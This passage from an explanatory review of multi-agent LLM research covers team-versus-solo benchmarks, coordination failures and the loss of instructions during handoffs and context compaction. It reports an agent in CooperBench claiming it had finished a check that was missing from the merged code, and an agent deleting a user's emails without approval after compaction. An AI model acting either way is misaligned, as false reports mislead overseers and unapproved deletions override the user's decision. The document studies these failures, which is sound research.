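The exact threshold is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to move together, so there are fewer than 260 independent observations. When the researchers allowed for this, the −0.236 coefficient was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.105$). The coefficient that remained significant links the lone agent's success rate to success in general. This is weak support for saturation, because it mostly shows that tasks that are easy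 for one agent are also easy for a team.

The better evidence comes from the two software benchmarks, where the threshold correctly predicted whether teamwork helped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The published scores reproduce this figure if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four teams beats the lone agent. The threshold was wrong only for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the model solved 65% of the tasks alone and 70% in a decentralised team, a difference of one task out of 20.

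Choosing the best of four noisy scores makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. If a lone agent scores low on its 20 tasks through bad luck, at least one of the four teams will probably beat it by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences. GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and 25% to 35% in the four teams.

A simple model in *PACE* suggests why some threshold should exist. Suppose each round of discussion turns a wrong agent right with probability $u$ and a right agent wrong with probability $v$. If a share $p$ of the agents are right beforehand, the expected change is

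$$(1-p)\,u - p\,v,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ exceeds $u/(u+v)$. With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.1$, discussion helps a group that is right half the time, raising it to 60%, but lowers a group that is right 90% of the time to 84%. As accuracy rises, there are fewer wrong agents to correct and more right ones to mislead. The threshold in this example is 75%. A threshold of 45% would require discussion to mislead right agents slightly more often than it corrects wrong ones. Since $u$ and $v$ depend on the model and the task, there is little reason to expect 45% everywhere.

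The 45% threshold is also a poor guide to where teams will succeed. On BrowseComp-Plus, lone agents scored well below it, yet the centralised team gained almost nothing and the independent team did much worse. On Workbench, lone agents scored well above it, and the decentralised team still gained 6%. The benchmark with the largest gains has a low lone-agent score and work that divides easily, while the one with the largest losses has a fairly high score and strictly sequential work. Six benchmarks are too few to tell whether the lone-agent score or the structure of the work explains the difference.

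Better models don't necessarily make teams obsolete, even if the threshold is real. A stronger model will pass 45% on today's tasks, but people may then give it harder tasks and it will fall short again. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. Google's older models gained less from teams on the same benchmark, so better models had not removed the benefit of teams there.

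### What changed between versions

The claims became more modest as the study grew. In a January 2026 post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues described 180 configurations on four benchmarks and "the first quantitative scaling principles for AI agent systems". Their equation accounted for about half of the variation in success ($R^2$ = 0.513). Adding the two software benchmarks brought the total to 260 configurations, and the $R^2$ on held-out data fell to 0.373. Replacing a general intelligence score with each model's average success as a lone agent raised it to 0.413.

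Measures of coordination add little to the equation's predictive power. A version with only the model's intelligence score, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The other 16 coefficients, which include all the measures of messages, overhead and errors, add 0.013.

According to the January post, the equation also identified the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks". The journal version describes these as held-out configurations, and they came from the same benchmarks as the old ones. For all three newer models, the equation picked the hybrid team, which was never the best. In the journal, the researchers describe their threshold as a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right. It can help decide whether a team is worth trying on work that resembles the benchmarks, but a short trial on the actual work would be better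 evidence.

### Two meanings of "error amplification"

The post claimed that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. It described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. This can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as lone agents, because lone agents already failed on 53% of tasks.

The fuller version of the study separates two measures. *Trace-level* error amplification is an estimate, from the tokens in the agents' recorded work, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. On this measure, a lone agent scores 1, centralised teams 4.4, hybrid teams 5.1, decentralised teams 7.8 and independent teams 17.2. *Task-level* error amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the lone agent's:

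$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - \text{team's success rate}}{1 - \text{lone agent's success rate}}.$$

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over all six benchmarks, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time and the lone agent 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.18 times as often. Centralised teams failed 1.01 times as often as the lone agent.

The task-level measure matters most for choosing a design because it concerns finished work. The trace-level measure is also harder to interpret. Its highest value, 17.2, comes from the only team whose members exchange no messages, so it can't reflect mistakes passing from agent to agent. When the equation includes the other measures of coordination, trace-level amplification has no detectable effect of its own on success ($p = 0.658$). It does seem to matter in combination with the lone agent's success rate, and that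 effect remains after correcting for having only six benchmarks. Neither ratio measures how errors compound when agents pass a task down a chain.

### Discussion compared with more attempts

The independent teams in this study were also weaker than they needed to be, because a script joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. A common alternative is to ask one model the same question several times and keep the most frequent answer, which requires no communication.

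*PACE* uses data from Choi and colleagues (2025) to show how much the choice of baseline matters. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that answered and then debated were right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote among the same five agents' first answers, taken before any of them had read the others, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate started from those answers and used more tokens, but ended up about three points less accurate than the vote.

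Because debaters read one another's answers, a fair comparison would allow the lone model far more than five attempts. With $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, in which each agent reads the others' answers from the previous round, a debate uses as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

single attempts, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds, and answers as long as the question, this comes to 20 attempts.

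*PACE* reports the same pattern in a wider audit of nine studies. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 of the comparisons that also reported a baseline with several attempts. In 53 of those 123, the gain disappeared against that baseline. Across the audit, teams scored on average about four percentage points lower than baselines that had several attempts or a matched budget. Most of these studies use questions with a known answer, which makes voting easy. There is no obvious way to take a majority vote on open-ended work, such as five rewrites of an online shop's checkout page.

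*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* compares one agent with five kinds of team given the same budget of reasoning tokens. It tests Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 on questions that require linking several facts. With 100 tokens, too few for any useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29% and a debating team 37%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the debating team 38%. At 500 tokens and every larger budget, the single agent ranked first or was statistically tied with the top system.

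The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a lone agent can read, and $M$ the messages that agents write from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that makes perfect use of all the material has nothing to gain from reading a summary instead.

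Real models use long texts imperfectly and may miss a fact in the middle of one. If a single agent uses its context poorly enough, a team whose members each read a short part and pass on what matters may do better. This exception is important for persistent agents, because an agent that has worked on a codebase for a week has a much longer history than one answering a quiz question, and that history may no longer fit in the model's context. Under the theory, teams could therefore be more useful on long jobs than they were in these experiments, though the experiments don't show that they are.

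### A forecasting test with one model

A fair comparison also has to control the information each agent has. A team that can run more searches than a lone agent may win because it has more information, even if it coordinates badly. To try to avoid this problem, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, organised Claude Opus 4.6 in five ways and asked each group to forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen. All the events were settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents couldn't search the web. Each group had the same tools, prompt template and maximum response length.

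The researchers split each arrangement's score into *calibration* (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and *discrimination* (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). They predicted how each arrangement would do on these measures, and three of the five predictions were right. Two arrangements offered a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than the other three.

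The evidence for any ranking is weak, though. Five arrangements make ten pairs to compare, so some differences will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, no difference between pairs was statistically significant. They also let each arrangement use as many tokens as its design required and reported the total afterwards. The arrangements therefore had the same information but not the same compute, so the experiment can't settle whether a team beats one agent on the same budget.

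### When the group gets larger

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents. A lone agent took 7 turns, and they extrapolate to about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, under a fixed budget, each agent can do too little reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. The extrapolation is based on a few averages from small teams. In a separate trial of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

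*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study for NTT Research and Harvard University, tested much larger groups. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the agents exchange guesses in pairs to work out the country. The groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents, according to NTT Research's own summary (Shaw, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*). Accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell.

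As groups grew, they agreed on a wrong country less often but split into lasting camps more often. In one example with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence between them, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has vertical red and white bands. An agent that sees only a border between white and red can't tell the two flags apart, and a large group may include enough such agents to keep supporting one another's answer.

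Accuracy is the average share of agents that end up with the right country. If the right answer is France and 60% of a group choose it while 40% choose Peru, the group scores 0.6, even though a final vote would pick France. The drop in accuracy beyond 16 agents may therefore matter less to an owner who needs only one answer. The experiment also doesn't show whether a team outperforms one agent, because it didn't test a single agent that could see the whole flag.

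It does give some evidence about group size. The researchers didn't hold the budget fixed, and Shaw reports that token use rose with every added agent. The largest groups therefore did worse than 16 agents despite using more tokens, which is stronger evidence against them than a loss on an equal budget would be. But the decline occurred when copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, communicated in pairs, and other ways of communicating gave different results. When eight agents could all see one another's reports, changing only the instructions for weighing those reports raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against treating their results as conclusions about deployed swarms, and Shaw notes that the peak at 16 agents is specific to this task, model and design.

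### A large team on real work

Anthropic's August 2026 search for security flaws used a newer model on more realistic work. With Claude Mythos Preview, connected agents found 266 flaws, and separate agents found 21 on a smaller budget. If the separate agents had been given the same budget and had kept finding flaws at the same rate, they would have found about 87. Inside the core directories, the two methods were about equally efficient.

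The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the connected agents missed 9 of the 21 flaws the separate agents found, despite using about four times as many tokens. An owner who wanted to find as many flaws as possible would have reason to use both methods, because assigning agents to particular files makes them look in places they might not choose themselves.

Besides choosing where to search, the connected agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and reviewed one another's reports. A separate arbiter agent decided which finds were valid and new. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future. The experiment can't show how much specialisation contributed, because the groups differed in how freely their agents could search as well as in the agents' contact with one another. The model also mattered a great deal, as a connected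 group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

Searching for flaws, like financial research, suits a team because the agents can work independently. An agent that overlooks a flaw in one file doesn't spoil another agent's work on a different file, and the team can combine what its members find. But when agents build a program together, one agent's mistake can break the others' work.

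## Where does shared work between equal agents break down?

Two agents can each write code that works on its own but fails when combined with the other's. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when neither agent is in charge. It has 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each, two agents add different features to the same program.

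### Two agents, one function

One of the tasks uses Jinja2, a Python library that fills templates with data, for example to build web pages. Jinja2 has a function that groups items, such as users by city. The first agent has to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The second has to add an option that lists the groups in reverse order. The two features are compatible, but both options belong in the list of settings at the top of the function, so both agents need to edit the same few lines.

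Each agent sees only its own feature's description and works in a separate copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. When both agents finish, Git, the standard software for tracking and combining changes to code, tries to merge their work. If the result doesn't pass the tests, a second method keeps both sides of every conflict. If that fails too, a small language model tries to resolve the conflicting lines. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

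In the Jinja2 task, the two agents exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words in total, nearly all about who would edit which lines. The first agent mentioned that its option should be off by default, to match another function in the library. The second agent included both options in its own version to avoid a conflict, but reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the pair failed the task. According to Khatua and colleagues, one sentence stating the exact default would have prevented this.

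The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers also wrote a joint solution for each group of features and confirmed that it passed every test, so the tasks are all solvable. The separate solutions they wrote for the two features conflict in 77% of tasks, so most pairs of agents can't succeed by ignoring each other and relying on a clean merge.

### How much the pairs lost

As a baseline, the researchers assigned both features to one agent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed nearly half the tasks when working alone and roughly a quarter when working in pairs. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

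| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of the solo result lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The paper's abstract gives a different figure, an average drop of 30% in agents' success rates when they work together. That average covers all five models, while the claim that pairs do about half as well covers only the leading ones. The weakest model rarely succeeded even alone, so including it lowers the average loss, but not to 30%. Adding up the published counts gives a loss of 46%, and an appendix estimate that weights each difficulty level equally gives 41%. The paper doesn't show how the 30% was calculated, so the other two figures are safer to use.

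These losses are much larger than those Kim and colleagues found on software tasks. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair had twice the budget of a lone agent, and a shortage of actions can't explain the losses. But neither agent could see its partner's code, while human programmers working on separate copies can normally read each other's changes and merge early to see what breaks. Part of the loss therefore comes from the isolation that the researchers imposed.

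The gap between solo and paired performance was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. This is partly because the researchers measured difficulty by how many of the models failed alone, and a pair can't do worse than a single agent on a task that no model can solve alone.

In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent added its own feature, as in the main benchmark, some decline was inevitable because the merged program had more tests to pass. If features fail independently, a 69% success rate for pairs implies that each feature works about 83% of the time, and that four features would all work about 47% of the time. The observed 30% is lower, suggesting that extra agents also interfered with one another, though the margin of error is wide with only 46 tasks.

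*Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising agents, reports newer scores. On 47 of the task pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone and 13 times in the benchmark's own two-agent arrangement, so a newer model still lost half its solo result. Two Opus 4.6 agents working under Relic succeeded 28 times. The difference between 28 and 26 could easily be chance, but the difference between 28 and 13 probably isn't. Since the model was the same, Relic's way of organising the agents seems to have removed most or all of the loss.

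These are the developers' own figures on a small part of the benchmark. On a larger set of 469 pairs, which excludes tasks that Relic's developers class as broken, they report 79% for their system. The best published result on that set was 59% for equal peers and 74% for a team with a lead agent. The systems may have used different models, so these scores are a poor guide to how much the organisation alone contributes.

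### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues reran the benchmark without the message channel to measure its effect. With GPT-5, an ordinary Git merge succeeded on 14% of tasks when the agents couldn't communicate and 20% when they could. When the software could also keep both sides of a conflict, the success rate was about 27% with or without messages, and after the last step it was 27.9% in both cases. Across the five models, the average was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

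Messages therefore helped mainly with conflicts that fairly simple software could resolve. Communication also took up as much as 20% of some models' steps, split about evenly between plans, questions and status updates.

The researchers distinguish *spatial* coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from *semantic* coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). The agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. But code that merges without conflicts can still fail if the two agents assume different default values.

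The instructions may have encouraged the imbalance. The prompt required agents to prevent merge conflicts, share specific line ranges early and divide each file into sections that don't overlap. It included no instruction to agree on default values or on how their features should behave together. The agents largely did what the prompt emphasised, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether they could have agreed on these things if asked.

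A merge can also lose work without producing a conflict. In one task, an agent added two functions to a file while its partner rewrote the surrounding code. The partner predicted that the changes would combine cleanly, and Git reported no conflicts. But the merged program no longer contained the first agent's functions, and it crashed when the tests tried to load them.

### Broken promises and wrong beliefs

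Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed pairs and assigned each failure to one underlying cause. In 42% of cases, an agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, but the partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one example, each agent announced where it would put its part of a shared set of text filters, but the first agent then wrote its code as though the second agent's part would never arrive.

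In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the check as finished, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't open the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were communication failures. For instance, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner would prefer and never got an answer.

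The shares come from only 50 cases, split 21, 16 and 13, so another sample might put them in a different order. Assigning a single cause to each failure also takes some judgement. If an agent's partner has made three vague promises and kept one, it is hard to say whether the agent was wrong to ignore the next.

The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that training could contribute to the wrong beliefs by teaching models to be cautious about claims they can't verify. This caution is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model, but a partner working on a separate copy of the code makes many true claims that the model can't verify.

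Successful pairs more often made commitments specific enough to rely on. In some pairs, one agent proposed two complete ways of dividing the work and asked the other to pick one. In others, both agents confirmed exactly which lines each would be responsible for. These habits were rare, but the agents adopted them without being prompted. Khatua and colleagues recommend building on them, for example by having agents paste the exact definition of any function they both depend on.

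### Puzzles that one agent can solve

A pair of coding agents may fail because they coordinate badly or because the programming is hard. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tries to separate these causes with 32 puzzles chosen to be easy for one agent. Two agents each get a different view of the puzzle, and neither view is enough to solve it. The agents exchange messages until one declares an answer final or they reach 50 exchanges. A language model extracts the answer from the conversation, and a program scores it from 0 to 1.

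The *collaboration tax* is the coordination gap on these puzzles for two copies of the same model. It equals the model's average score with the whole puzzle minus the pair's average score when each copy has one view. The researchers ran every puzzle 50 times in each arrangement with 11 models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

They also added a useful control, in which a single agent receives the two partial views and has to combine them itself.

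| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, two partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through mazes and maps | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relationships, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints, such as meeting schedules | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Combining the views is easy for one agent, which loses only 0.03 to 0.05. Two agents lose a further four to six times that amount, even though each could paste its whole view into its first message. Team theory predicts almost no loss when sharing information is this easy, so the problem must be how the agents wrote and used their messages. The low solo score on mazes shows, however, that the puzzles weren't easy for every model.

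Weaker models lost more when working in pairs, and the weakest lost about half their solo scores. The published scores imply that GPT-5 averaged 0.99 alone and 0.93 with a copy of itself, a loss of about 6%. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than the same models alone. One strong agent can make up for a weak one. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35, but one copy paired with Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.73.

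GPT-5's loss is much smaller on puzzles (6%) than on CooperBench (42%). Scoring explains some of the difference, because a puzzle can earn partial credit and a pair of features can't. A puzzle's facts also stay fixed and fit into one message, while a partner's code is longer and keeps changing after the partner has described it. Strong models seem to be good at exchanging fixed facts and worse at keeping track of a partner's unfinished work.

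Sun and colleagues trace the loss to four steps that failed pairs tend to miss:

- Grounding means that every claim comes from something an agent can actually see. A Sonnet 4.5 agent listed the walls on its map with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner never questioned the list, and the pair planned a route using walls in the wrong places.
- Querying means asking the partner for a specific fact. Two GPT-4o mini agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle but never asked for one. They got 1 of 12 entries right.
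- Integration means writing down the combined picture before deciding. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents agreed on the first move through a maze and then ended the conversation.
- Re-derivation means that the other agent works through the answer again before the pair submits it. In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall in one square, proposed a route through that square and submitted it in the same message.

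The labels show only that the failures tend to occur together, not that one leads to the next, although the researchers call this a cascade. About two-thirds of failed attempts missed at least two steps, and 13% missed none. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed moderately to substantially with four human experts.

Changing the agents' instructions gives better evidence of cause. Sun and colleagues added four rules, one for each step, which told agents to cite the source of every claim, ask at least one specific question, write out the combined facts, and recompute the answer before submitting it. Together, the rules closed 38% of the gap (95% confidence interval about 24% to 52%). Without the recomputation rule, they closed only 10%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pairs in this test averaged 0.40 before the change, compared with about 0.62 across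 all 11 models, so stronger models may benefit less.

### Which failures recur

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which now draws on 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises. *System design issues* include agents that disregard their assigned role and systems with no rule for when to stop. *Inter-agent misalignment* covers breakdowns between agents, and *task verification* covers missing or mistaken checks.

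Several of these failures closely match what happened to the coding pairs and the puzzle pairs.

| Failure | Coding pairs | Puzzle pairs | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent lacks a fact and doesn't get it | Direct questions go unanswered | Neither agent asks for a specific fact | Failing to ask for clarification |
| An agent receives information but doesn't use it | The partner's stated plan is ignored | Nobody combines the two views | Ignoring another agent's input |
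| Nobody checks a claim | Work reported as finished is missing | Nobody recomputes the answer | No verification, or incorrect verification |

The frequency of each failure is harder to establish. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives shares of 42%, 37% and 21% for MAST's three groups, but attributes them to a version with only about 200 runs. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks on the work agents pass to one another, warns that the figures have changed between versions. The runs also come from fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents within each system behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of MAST's categories, such as losing the conversation history, don't apply when each agent keeps its own history.

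Failures can be common without ruining the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. For all three models in the study, incorrect verification separated failure from success better than any other category. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The agents were carrying out investigations, not working as teams of equals, but the result fits the importance of recomputation in the puzzles. In an example from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting test with Claude Opus 4.6, later agents in a sequence committed to a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

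MAST describes what went wrong, but it doesn't establish whether an agent misjudged its partner. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) examined 242 MAST runs with a misalignment label. Only 39 (16%) met its criteria for one agent clearly failing to account for what another knew, believed or intended. In one of these, a coding agent wrote a time in hours and minutes where a scheduling program accepts only a whole hour. The testing agent could have spotted the misunderstanding from the code, but it went on to test the schedule.

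Khatua and colleagues think teamwork fails mainly because agents lack social intelligence, and the low share is some evidence against extending that view to agent failures in general. But Ishfaq and Melo used strict criteria, which also required a run to contain enough evidence for a clear question and answer, and 217 of their 242 runs came from one framework, MetaGPT. They also trained a small model on the 39 cases, but the training barely changed the model, so it remains unknown whether such practice would help.

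Debates between agents show a similar weakness in checking. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy based on 3,211 failed debates on subjects such as medicine, finance and short programming problems. Agents failed to recover from an error or accept a correction in 95% of these debates, and had trouble reaching agreement in 83%. The first figure is high partly because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

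Reasoning errors were equally common in the failed debates and the 500 successful ones used for comparison, at 35%. But agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates, compared with 20% of successful ones, and stuck with a wrong interpretation of the question in 60%, compared with 8%. Agreement problems rose sharply in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. The debaters ran on open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. Pitre and colleagues also caution that their taxonomy doesn't fully cover agents that develop software or coordinate through shared files.

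### Do better models or explicit roles help?

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that better models would not be enough without good organisation. Anthropic has since varied both the model and the organisation in an experiment published in August 2026. It had groups of 10 to 80 agents work for 12 hours on building a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five of its models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5.

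It also tried three prompts. The first told agents only to form teams and work together. The second specified teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. One was the share of pull requests that agents merged. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for somebody to accept it into the main copy of the code. The other was *code sharing*, which is the proportion of each file that other agents wrote, averaged over the files an agent worked on. Files in which the agent wrote more of the code count for more. For example, suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Other agents wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so its score is

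$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

A score near 0 means that the agent worked almost entirely on its own files.

The older models had trouble getting changes accepted. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. This problem was much worse in larger groups. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

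Newer models were therefore better at getting their work into one repository, and the improvement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was large. It is less clear that Sonnet 5's way of working is better than that of the Opus models. Human engineers also divide programs so that people rarely need to edit the same file. Working in separate files is a problem only if the parts don't fit together or several agents build the same thing, and Anthropic's two measures detect neither.

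All of the games were poor. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic says that its models have poor taste in this area and need a lot of human direction. It reports no game built by a single agent with the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the poor quality came from coordination. A single agent might have produced an equally bad game with far fewer pull requests.

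The three prompts made little difference. Pitre and colleagues likewise found that giving debaters explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed. Putting one debater in charge made groups switch between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall. Khatua and colleagues repeatedly refined their prompt in response to failures and report only marginal improvements.

Instructions can still help. The rules that Sun and colleagues added closed more than a third of the gap on puzzles. These rules told each agent what to do at a particular point in the conversation, rather than giving it a title. The most valuable one made each agent check its partner's answer before the pair submitted it. The same benefit may be harder to get in a shared codebase, because checking another agent's code properly can take nearly as much work as writing it, while retracing a route through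 a small maze takes a few lines.

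## What is lost when a task passes down a chain of agents?

When a task goes through a chain of handoffs, mistakes can accumulate and information can drop out, even when every agent wants to help.

### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose adding a payment option to the shop takes ten steps, with a different agent responsible for each. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step, $r$ the share of errors that a checker repairs before the next step begins, and $n$ the number of steps. If errors are independent and a single unrepaired one ruins the result, the chain succeeds with probability

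$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

If each step has a 5% error rate and there is no checker, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time. A checker that repairs 80% of errors cuts the error rate to 1% per step and raises the chain's success rate to about 90%.

The formula can mislead in several ways:

- Some errors are harmless, such as a misspelt comment in the code. If two in five errors don't affect the result, the unchecked chain succeeds 74% of the time instead of 60%.
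- A checker can share the blind spot of the agent it checks, especially if both run on the same model. If it can't see half the errors and repairs 80% of the rest, it repairs only 40% overall, and the checked chain succeeds 74% of the time instead of 90%.
- Errors cluster in difficult jobs. Suppose half of all jobs are so easy that no step ever fails, while each step of the others fails 10% of the time. The average error rate is still 5%, but the unchecked chain succeeds on 67% of jobs, made up of all the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones.

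*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) allows a rough test of the arithmetic. The researchers had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, and paired each edit with its reverse. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merged the files in a fresh session. A perfect editor would restore the original. The researchers chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and scored how closely the final document matched the original.

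| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits if the loss rate stayed constant | Actual score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 72% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 56% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 41% | 48% |

The top three models lost 25% of the content on average, whereas a constant loss rate would imply 39%. All 19 models lost less than a constant rate would imply. A likely reason is that some documents, and some parts of each document, are easier to preserve than others, so the fragile parts break early and the rest holds up better. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 started almost level but finished 16 points apart, so a short trial doesn't reliably predict how a model will perform over a long chain.

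The type of document also mattered a lot. Python code survived almost intact with 17 of the 19 models, which is encouraging for the shop. But the seed documents were only a few thousand tokens each, and a real codebase is much larger.

### What a handoff leaves out

An agent that has worked on an online shop's checkout page for two days can't expect its successor to read everything it has seen, so it writes a short note. Suppose the shop's owner had said, "Make the checkout faster, but leave the fraud check alone, because we lost a lot of money last spring." The agent's note might read, "Checkout still slow. Most of the remaining delay is in the fraud check." The note passes on the task but leaves out the owner's limit and the reason for it, so the next agent will probably start with the fraud check.

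The same thing can happen to one agent working alone when the software shortens its history, because the agent is in effect handing the task to a later version of itself. Engineers call this shortening *compaction*, and they usually do it by replacing the history with a summary that the model writes.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, which replaced its earlier context with a summary. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions. Losing the instruction to wait made this much more likely. The summary left it out in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the instruction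 survived.

In wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of those tests used fairly small models, and some used long histories made by joining unrelated conversations. A model summarising one of these histories could reasonably omit an instruction from the first conversation because it no longer seemed to apply.

Stronger models doing more realistic work also lose instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other models. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't build the new program around the old one. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth, about two were missing. That benchmark contributed only two programs, but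 the pattern was similar in real sessions between users and coding agents, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often made no measurable difference to task scores. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover its progress from its own files, but a rule that the user stated in conversation may exist nowhere else. A test that scores only the finished program will therefore miss the loss of such a rule.

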